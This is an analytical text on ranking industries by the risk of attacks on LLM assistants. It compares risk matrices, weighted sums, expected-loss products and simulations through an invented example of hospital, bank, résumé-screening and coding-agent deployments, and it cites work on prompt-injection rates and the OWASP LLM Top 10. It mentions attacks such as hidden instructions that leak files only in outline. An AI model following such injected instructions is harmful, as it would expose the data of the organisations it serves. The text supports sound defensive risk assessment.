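Cyber incidents that affect several organisations can cause very large losses. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest such incidents in its data. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, which accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The median cost was \$90 million, according to Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition*, which also finds that supply-chain compromises led to the largest losses and the most secondary victims. Because Cyentia chose the largest incidents,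 the \$90 million does not indicate what an average incident costs. The 99% share probably also depends heavily on a few very large events, since state-affiliated attackers alone caused more than \$10 billion of the losses.

A shared failure can happen without an attacker. Moody's Ratings mentions that millions of Windows devices across many industries malfunctioned after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024.

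LLM deployments could fail together, since a flaw like EchoLeak can affect every business that uses the same product. But a shared product is also easier to fix. Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer by changing its own servers, whereas 10,000 separately built assistants would have needed 10,000 fixes. A large supplier may also have better defences than a shop could build, in which case sharing a product would lower the expected loss but raise the worst-case loss.

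An analyst could estimate an industry's worst year by taking each widely used product in turn, assuming that one attack works everywhere for a week, and adding up the harm. Hospitals and banks that use the same assistant would be in the same scenario, so their worst years could coincide. A government or insurer that covers both industries would have to plan for the two losses together.

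## Combining the evidence into a ranking, with a worked example

How an analyst combines the estimates of exposure, attack difficulty and impact can determine which industry ranks first. The invented example below compares an assistant that edits hospital records, a bank's customer assistant, a tool that screens résumés, and an agent that writes and runs code for software companies.

| | Hospital record assistant | Bank assistant | Résumé screener | Coding agent |
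|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Success probability | 5% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Loss per success | \$2 million | \$300,000 | \$5,000 | \$1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | \$200,000 | \$60,000 | \$25,000 | \$300,000 |
| Deployments | 2,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected total loss | \$400 million | \$30 million | \$500 million | \$1.5 billion |

The expected yearly loss is the product of the first three rows, and multiplying it by the number of deployments gives the total.

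| Ranked by | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | Résumé screener | Hospital | Coding agent | Bank |
| Expected loss per deployment | Coding agent | Hospital | Bank | Résumé screener |
| Expected total loss | Coding agent | Résumé screener | Hospital | Bank |

The résumé screener is the easiest to attack and has the lowest expected loss per deployment, but it ranks second in total expected loss because there are so many deployments. A red-team study would reveal only the ranking by ease of attack. The rest of the example mostly concerns the ranking by expected loss per deployment.

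### A likelihood-impact matrix

With a matrix like the one in the OWASP Risk Rating, an analyst might divide the four deployments like this:

| Successful attacks a year | Loss under \$10,000 | \$10,000 to \$500,000 | Over \$500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 | Medium: résumé screener | High | High |
| 0.25 to 1 | Low | Medium | High: coding agent |
| Under 0.25 | Low | Low: bank | Medium: hospital |

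The matrix correctly puts the coding agent first. But it gives the hospital assistant and the résumé screener the same rating, although the hospital assistant's expected loss is eight times as high. It also rates the résumé screener above the bank assistant, whose expected loss is more than twice as high.

Cox described both errors in his mathematical analysis *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He calls the first *range compression*, and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The second error also occurs with a real standard. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a US military standard puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

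Cox also found that if frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose a simpler matrix has one boundary at a 50% yearly chance of a successful attack and another at a loss of \$500,000. A deployment above one boundary is Medium, and one below both is Low.

| Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
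| 60% | \$150,000 | \$90,000 | Medium |
| 40% | \$350,000 | \$140,000 | Low |
| 15% | \$600,000 | \$90,000 | Medium |

The deployment with the lowest rating has the highest expected loss. An analyst who followed the matrix would always protect the wrong deployment, while one who chose at random would be right half the time. Attacks on LLMs may well follow this pattern, because organisations presumably guard their most dangerous permissions most carefully. In the main example, the hospital assistant has the largest loss per success and the fewest successes, and the résumé screener has the reverse.

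A matrix is also a poor guide to spending. Halving the success probability would save \$100,000 a year on the hospital assistant and \$12,500 on the résumé screener, but both systems would still be rated Medium. A matrix can still help people in a meeting explain why they disagree about a system.

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum puts each input on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians call the total a *composite indicator*, and the standard guide to building one is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook is about comparing countries, but the same steps apply to industries.

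A common way to scale an input is *min-max scaling*, which gives the lowest value 0, the highest 1 and the rest a proportional score in between:

$$\text{scaled value} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

| | Hospital | Bank | Résumé screener | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Scaled | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Loss per success, scaled | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
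| Score with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The coding agent has the highest expected loss but comes third. No choice of weights ranks it first, because the hospital assistant scores higher when loss gets more than about 8% of the weight, and the résumé screener scores higher when loss gets less than about 66%.

The problem arises partly because the résumé screener's five successes a year squeeze the other three deployments into the bottom 4% of the scale. The OECD warns people who build indicators to watch for such extreme values. If the analyst dropped the résumé screener and rescaled, the coding agent would score 0.71, the hospital assistant 0.50 and the bank assistant 0.25. The coding agent would then rank above the hospital assistant, even though neither had changed.

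A weighted sum also lets a low value on one input offset a high value on another, which the OECD calls *compensability*. This makes sense for some purposes, such as averaging a student's marks. But an assistant that no attacker can reach has an expected loss of zero, and it would still score about 0.5 if a successful attack on it would cost \$2 million.

Taking logarithms first removes both problems, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding the logarithms of the two inputs, with equal weights and no rescaling, gives the same ranking as multiplying the inputs.

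### Where the weights come from

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a weighted sum over types of attack:

$$\text{total risk} = \sum_a w(a) \sum_v P(v \mid a)\, I(v)$$

Here *P* is the probability that attack type *a* exploits weakness *v*, *I* is the resulting damage, and *w* is the weight of the attack type. Maloyan suggests basing the weights on how often each attack happens or on attackers' presumed motivation.

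With the first choice, *w* is the number of attempts a year. If *I* is in dollars, the total is the expected yearly loss, so the formula is a product summed over attack types. Motivation is harder to justify as a weight because motivated attackers make more attempts, so an analyst who raised the weight for both motivation and frequency would count motivation twice. Maloyan also suggests CVSS scores for *I*, but these are ordinal, so the total would no longer represent an amount.

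The inner sum can overstate the risk too. Suppose a hidden instruction could leak the same file through either of two weaknesses, each with a 60% probability. Adding the probabilities gives 1.2 leaks per attempt. Maloyan's separate measure of robustness avoids this by counting only the most exploitable weakness for each attack type, but it leaves out damage, so it can't replace the risk formula in a comparison of industries.

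Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, rank models rather than industries. They score each model with a weighted sum of the success rate of prompt injection, the success rate of attacks that make a model produce malicious code, and the severity of tampering during training. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.95, of the five models they ranked, all of which are now old. They took the inputs from other researchers' studies and chose a weighted sum because the data were too sparse and varied for a statistical model.

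They describe the weights as "expert-informed" and say they reflect real-world impact. That is a weaker justification than an attack frequency, which others could measure and dispute. No choice of weights can make up for inputs from studies that defined success differently, a problem that also made it hard to rank industries by their separate red-team studies.

The analytic hierarchy process (*AHP*) makes expert judgement more systematic by having experts compare the inputs two at a time and calculating weights from their answers. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scheme for rating models in financial work, recommends AHP and several alternatives to firms that need their own weights. Its default weights are "practitioner-informed but not empirically derived". It uses equal weights for its main results, on the grounds that the gap between the leading models and a weaker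 open one is too large for any plausible weights to reverse.

An analyst can check whether the weights affect the ranking by comparing the systems in pairs. The coding agent suffers more successful attacks than the bank assistant, and each one causes greater losses, so the coding agent ranks as riskier under any positive weights. In each of the other five pairs, one system suffers more successful attacks but the other loses more per attack, so the weights may decide the order.

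Different weights can suit different readers. *Seclens* (2026), which evaluates how well models find security flaws, uses one pool of 35 measures but gives each of five roles, such as a head of security or a head of AI, its own weights. In a comparison of industries, a health regulator might give most weight to injuries and an insurer to insured losses. Publishing one set of weights as correct would hide that the weights depend on the reader's priorities.

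### A product

Multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the loss per successful attack gives an expected loss in dollars a year. The calculation needs no weights, because the units determine how the inputs combine. An analyst can add up the expected losses across deployments or compare them with the cost of a defence. The method works only with measured quantities, not with ordinal scores such as those from AIVSS.

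Multiplying the three inputs also multiplies their errors. If each input could be twice or half its estimated value, the product could be eight times too high or too low. An input that nobody has measured, such as the number of attempts on hospital assistants, therefore affects the product as much as one that testers have measured carefully.

The product is also an average, and the loss in any actual year may never equal it. The hospital assistant's average of \$200,000 a year comes from no loss in most years and a \$2 million loss in an occasional year.

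### A simulated loss distribution

A simulation keeps that difference. For each imaginary year, a program draws the number of attempts, decides at random whether each one succeeds, draws a loss for each success and adds up the losses. After many thousands of simulated years, the analyst can see both the average annual loss and the losses in bad years. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* was written during the development of RISKEE, a tool of this general kind that works from *attack trees*, diagrams that break an attack into the steps it requires.

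For the four deployments, with attempts and losses fixed at the values in the first table, the results can be calculated exactly.

| | Hospital | Bank | Résumé screener | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any successful attack in a year | 10% | 18% | Over 99% | 26% |
| Loss in the median year | \$0 | \$0 | \$25,000 | \$0 |
| Loss reached at least one year in 20 | \$2 million | \$300,000 | \$45,000 | \$1 million |

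Only the résumé screener causes any loss in a typical year, but the hospital assistant causes the largest loss in a bad year. A small clinic that a single \$2 million loss would bankrupt should give more weight to bad-year losses than to average losses.

To get totals for a whole industry, the simulation must also let deployments that share a product fail together. This is easy to program, but it requires an estimate of the probability of a shared failure. Simulating a million years instead of a thousand reduces random noise in the results but adds no evidence about attacks.

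Simulation is the best of the four methods when an analyst has a range for each input. The product is a good first step, and it is enough if only the average matters. A weighted sum is mainly useful for combining things that have no common unit, and a matrix is mainly useful for starting a discussion.

### Rank ranges and tiers

Suppose the hospital assistant's 5% success probability comes from a test in which three of 60 attempts succeeded. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 14%, before allowing for any difference between the test and real attacks. If the analyst widens the range slightly, to between 1% and 15%, the expected yearly loss is between \$40,000 and \$600,000, a range that includes the coding agent's \$300,000.

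The next table shows how the hospital assistant's rank depends on its true success probability if the other three estimates are exact. The last two columns give the chance of each rank under two assumptions about how that probability is distributed between 1% and 15%. Either it is uniformly distributed, or its logarithm is, so that a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 5% and 10%.

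| Success probability | Expected yearly loss | Rank | Equal values | Equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | \$40,000 to \$60,000 | Third | 4% | 15% |
| 1.5% to 7.5% | \$60,000 to \$300,000 | Second | 43% | 59% |
| 7.5% to 15% | \$300,000 to \$600,000 | First | 54% | 26% |

The hospital assistant is more likely than not to rank first under one assumption and probably ranks second under the other, so a range alone doesn't settle the order. An analyst who simulates from a range should say which values they treated as likely.

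A report of this example should give *rank ranges*: first or second for the coding agent, first to third for the hospital assistant, second or third for the bank assistant, and fourth for the résumé screener. In a real comparison, all the inputs would be uncertain, so the ranges would be wider. The analyst would draw every input at random thousands of times, rank the deployments after each draw, and report the ranks that cover, say, 90% of the draws.

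More testing could narrow the ranges. If 30 of 600 attempts succeeded instead of three of 60, the interval would shrink to about 3% to 7%, which would put the hospital assistant second. The uncertainty would not change which total is largest, because the hospital total would be between \$80 million and \$1.2 billion, below the coding agents' \$1.5 billion.

*Tiers* group deployments whose order is unclear. One rule is to separate two deployments only if one has the higher loss in at least 90% of draws. With equal proportions, the coding agent has a higher loss than the hospital assistant in 74% of draws, and the hospital assistant has a higher loss than the bank assistant in 85%, so each pair should share a tier. But the coding agent has a higher loss than the bank assistant in every draw, so those two should be in different tiers, and no set of tiers satisfies all three conditions. A threshold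 of 80% would resolve the conflict by putting the bank assistant in its own tier. The analyst should choose the threshold before seeing the results, because it can determine which deployments are in the top tier.

The OWASP Top 10 for 2026 is a real example of a ranking that combines a practitioners' vote with incident records. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, examined how firmly these two sources determine its order. Both help to lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication. They made 16,000 random draws, each combining a plausible set of incident rates with a plausible vote result, and ranked the risks in each draw.

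| Tier | Risks | Result of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Leading pair | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure | In the top three in 99% and 95% of draws |
| Middle | Excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning | Overlapping ranges |
| Tail | Unbounded consumption | In the top five in about a third of draws |
| Tail | Misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, improper output handling | Each in the top five in fewer than one draw in 20 |

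Lambros and Wilson call prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure joint leaders, because combining scores put prompt injection first and combining ranks put sensitive information disclosure first. They also decline to put the last four risks in order, whereas OWASP's published list ranks all ten.

The 99% depends on giving the vote 75% of the weight in every draw, so it is not the probability that prompt injection is truly one of the three greatest risks. In the incident data alone, prompt injection ranked 12th of 20 candidate risks, with a 90% interval from fourth to 18th. Lambros and Wilson chose the weights because the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and the incident data are noisy. That purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how accurate the vote is, and only about 29 people voted.

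### Testing the choices

The OECD recommends recalculating a composite indicator after changing the inputs, the scaling, the treatment of missing data, the weights and the aggregation method. If an industry stays near the top in every recalculation, its position doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

Foundjem and colleagues ran one such test. Because popular models attract more reported attacks, they divided each model family's attack count by an index of popularity, based on downloads and academic citations. This moved small BERT models from fifth place, with 37 attacks, to second. They then left out each component of the index in turn and reported that no model in the top five moved by more than one place. But BERT is first in one of their revised lists and fifth in another, so it must have moved by more than one place.

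Min-max scaling causes a deeper problem with the index, which leaving out one ingredient wouldn't reveal. The least popular family gets an index of 0, and the formula adds 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero, so a single attack on that family would count as 10,000. An analyst comparing industries should divide attacks by an estimated number of deployments rather than by a scaled index.

A ranking can pass all these tests and still be wrong, so it also needs checking against outside evidence. Cox noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and newer methods are often checked by asking people whether they agree with the results. *FRAME* (2025), which presents a method for ranking threats to machine-learning systems, asked the systems' owners whether they agreed with its top five threats and asked experts to rate its accuracy from 1 to 10. If owners and experts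 share a misconception, they will approve a ranking that repeats it. Asking them for their own ranking before showing them the result would be a stricter test.

Foundjem and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the severity of software flaws. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63 with CVSS scores and 0.58 with the costs of 87 recorded AI incidents. The correlation with CVSS is weak support for the model because its training score was calculated from CVSS. The correlation with cost is more useful because a risk ranking should predict cost. The equivalent test for an industry ranking would be to publish it now and compare it with next year's insurance claims.

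### If attackers change targets

All four methods normally treat the number of attempts as a fixed input. But attackers may move to easier or richer targets. The number of attempts then depends on success probability and loss, and protecting one industry can change the risk in another. Foundjem and colleagues similarly warn that attackers may switch to less commonly attacked stages of a model's development.

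In the example, the 500 bank assistants together face 10,000 attempts a year. Suppose the banks halve the probability that an attempt succeeds to 0.5%, and attackers respond by moving half of those attempts to hospitals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on each bank assistant | 20 | 10 |
| Expected loss per bank assistant | \$60,000 | \$15,000 |
| Attempts on each hospital assistant | 2 | 4.5 |
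| Expected loss per hospital assistant | \$200,000 | \$450,000 |

The hospital assistant overtakes the coding agent although nothing about the hospital has changed. The banks' total loss falls by \$22.5 million, and the hospitals' total loss rises by \$500 million.

Attackers may not move so freely, however. Somebody who hides instructions in a résumé wants a job and has no reason to attack a hospital. A thief who steals from bank customers may not know how to make money from medical records. Attackers care about their own gain, which can be much smaller than the victim's loss. For example, a breach might cost a hospital \$2 million but earn the thief \$20,000.

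A defence can also be worth more than the product implies, because attackers adapt. Suppose each attempt on a bank costs the attacker \$100 and a success earns \$20,000. At a success probability of 1%, the average profit per attempt is \$100. At 0.5% it is zero, so the attacker may give up, which would reduce the bank's loss to zero rather than by half.

Even if attackers don't move between industries, they may pick out the weakest deployments within one. Suppose the banks' 1% success rate is an average, with half the assistants immune and half at 2%. If attackers made all their attempts on the vulnerable half, they would succeed twice as often, and the expected loss per deployment would be \$120,000 instead of \$60,000.

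The objection therefore limits a ranking's use for prediction more than its use as a description. An analyst can state the period the attempt counts cover and add a scenario or two in which attackers with the same motive move between industries. The analyst should also report success probability and loss separately, so that readers can recalculate the result if the number of attempts changes.

### Whether a precise ranking misleads

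The OECD's handbook describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single figure. "Aggregators" think such a figure can capture something real and attract policymakers' attention, while "non-aggregators" would stop at a set of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The non-aggregators have a strong case against ranking industries by the risk of LLM attacks. A reader who sees hospitals in second place and banks in third will assume that somebody has measured a difference, even though a few more successes in a small test could have reversed the order.

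Tiers reduce that danger but bring back some of the matrix's faults. Two industries in the same tier may have expected losses that differ severalfold, while two on either side of a boundary may be almost equal. An insurer also can't set a premium from a label such as "high". Tiers are still better than a matrix if the analyst calculates the losses before grouping the industries, because the groups then reflect how well the evidence separates the industries, and the original figures remain available.

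The most defensible format is probably a list of tiers that shows each industry's estimated loss, the range of that estimate and the industry's rank range. If the rank range covers nearly every position, the analyst should leave the industry unranked and say what measurement is missing.

### What to publish with a ranking

The OECD recommends documenting each stage of the work as it is finished and making it possible to break an indicator down into its original data. The record for a comparison of attacks on LLMs should contain at least the items below. The last column continues the invented hospital example.

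| Item | What to state | Hospital record assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one deployment, and in which industry and activity | One assistant that reads patients' messages and edits records |
| Date | When each input was measured | Tests in September 2026; attempts from January to August |
| Models | Exact versions and settings | One named version, with extended reasoning on |
| Attempt budget | Attempts per scenario, and whether attackers could adapt | Six scenarios, ten adaptive attempts each |
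| Safeguards | Filters, permissions and human checks during the test | Input filter on; a clinician approves medication changes |
| Impact measure | Which harms count, in what unit, and who bears them | Hospital's financial loss; injuries listed separately |
| Weights | Their values and source, or the formula used instead | None; attempts × success probability × loss |
| Missing data | What nobody measured, and what the analyst assumed | No attempt counts from small hospitals; assumed equal to large ones |

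Missing data can easily make a risk look low. Foundjem and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 got a lower overall score than other models because data were missing for two of the three kinds of attack, though it was highly vulnerable to the third. Suppose an industry scores 0.9 on one of three equally weighted inputs and nobody has measured the other two. Treating the blanks as zero gives 0.3, and averaging only the known input gives 0.9. The analyst should instead publish the range from 0.3 to 0.97, which allows each blank to be anything from 0 to 1.
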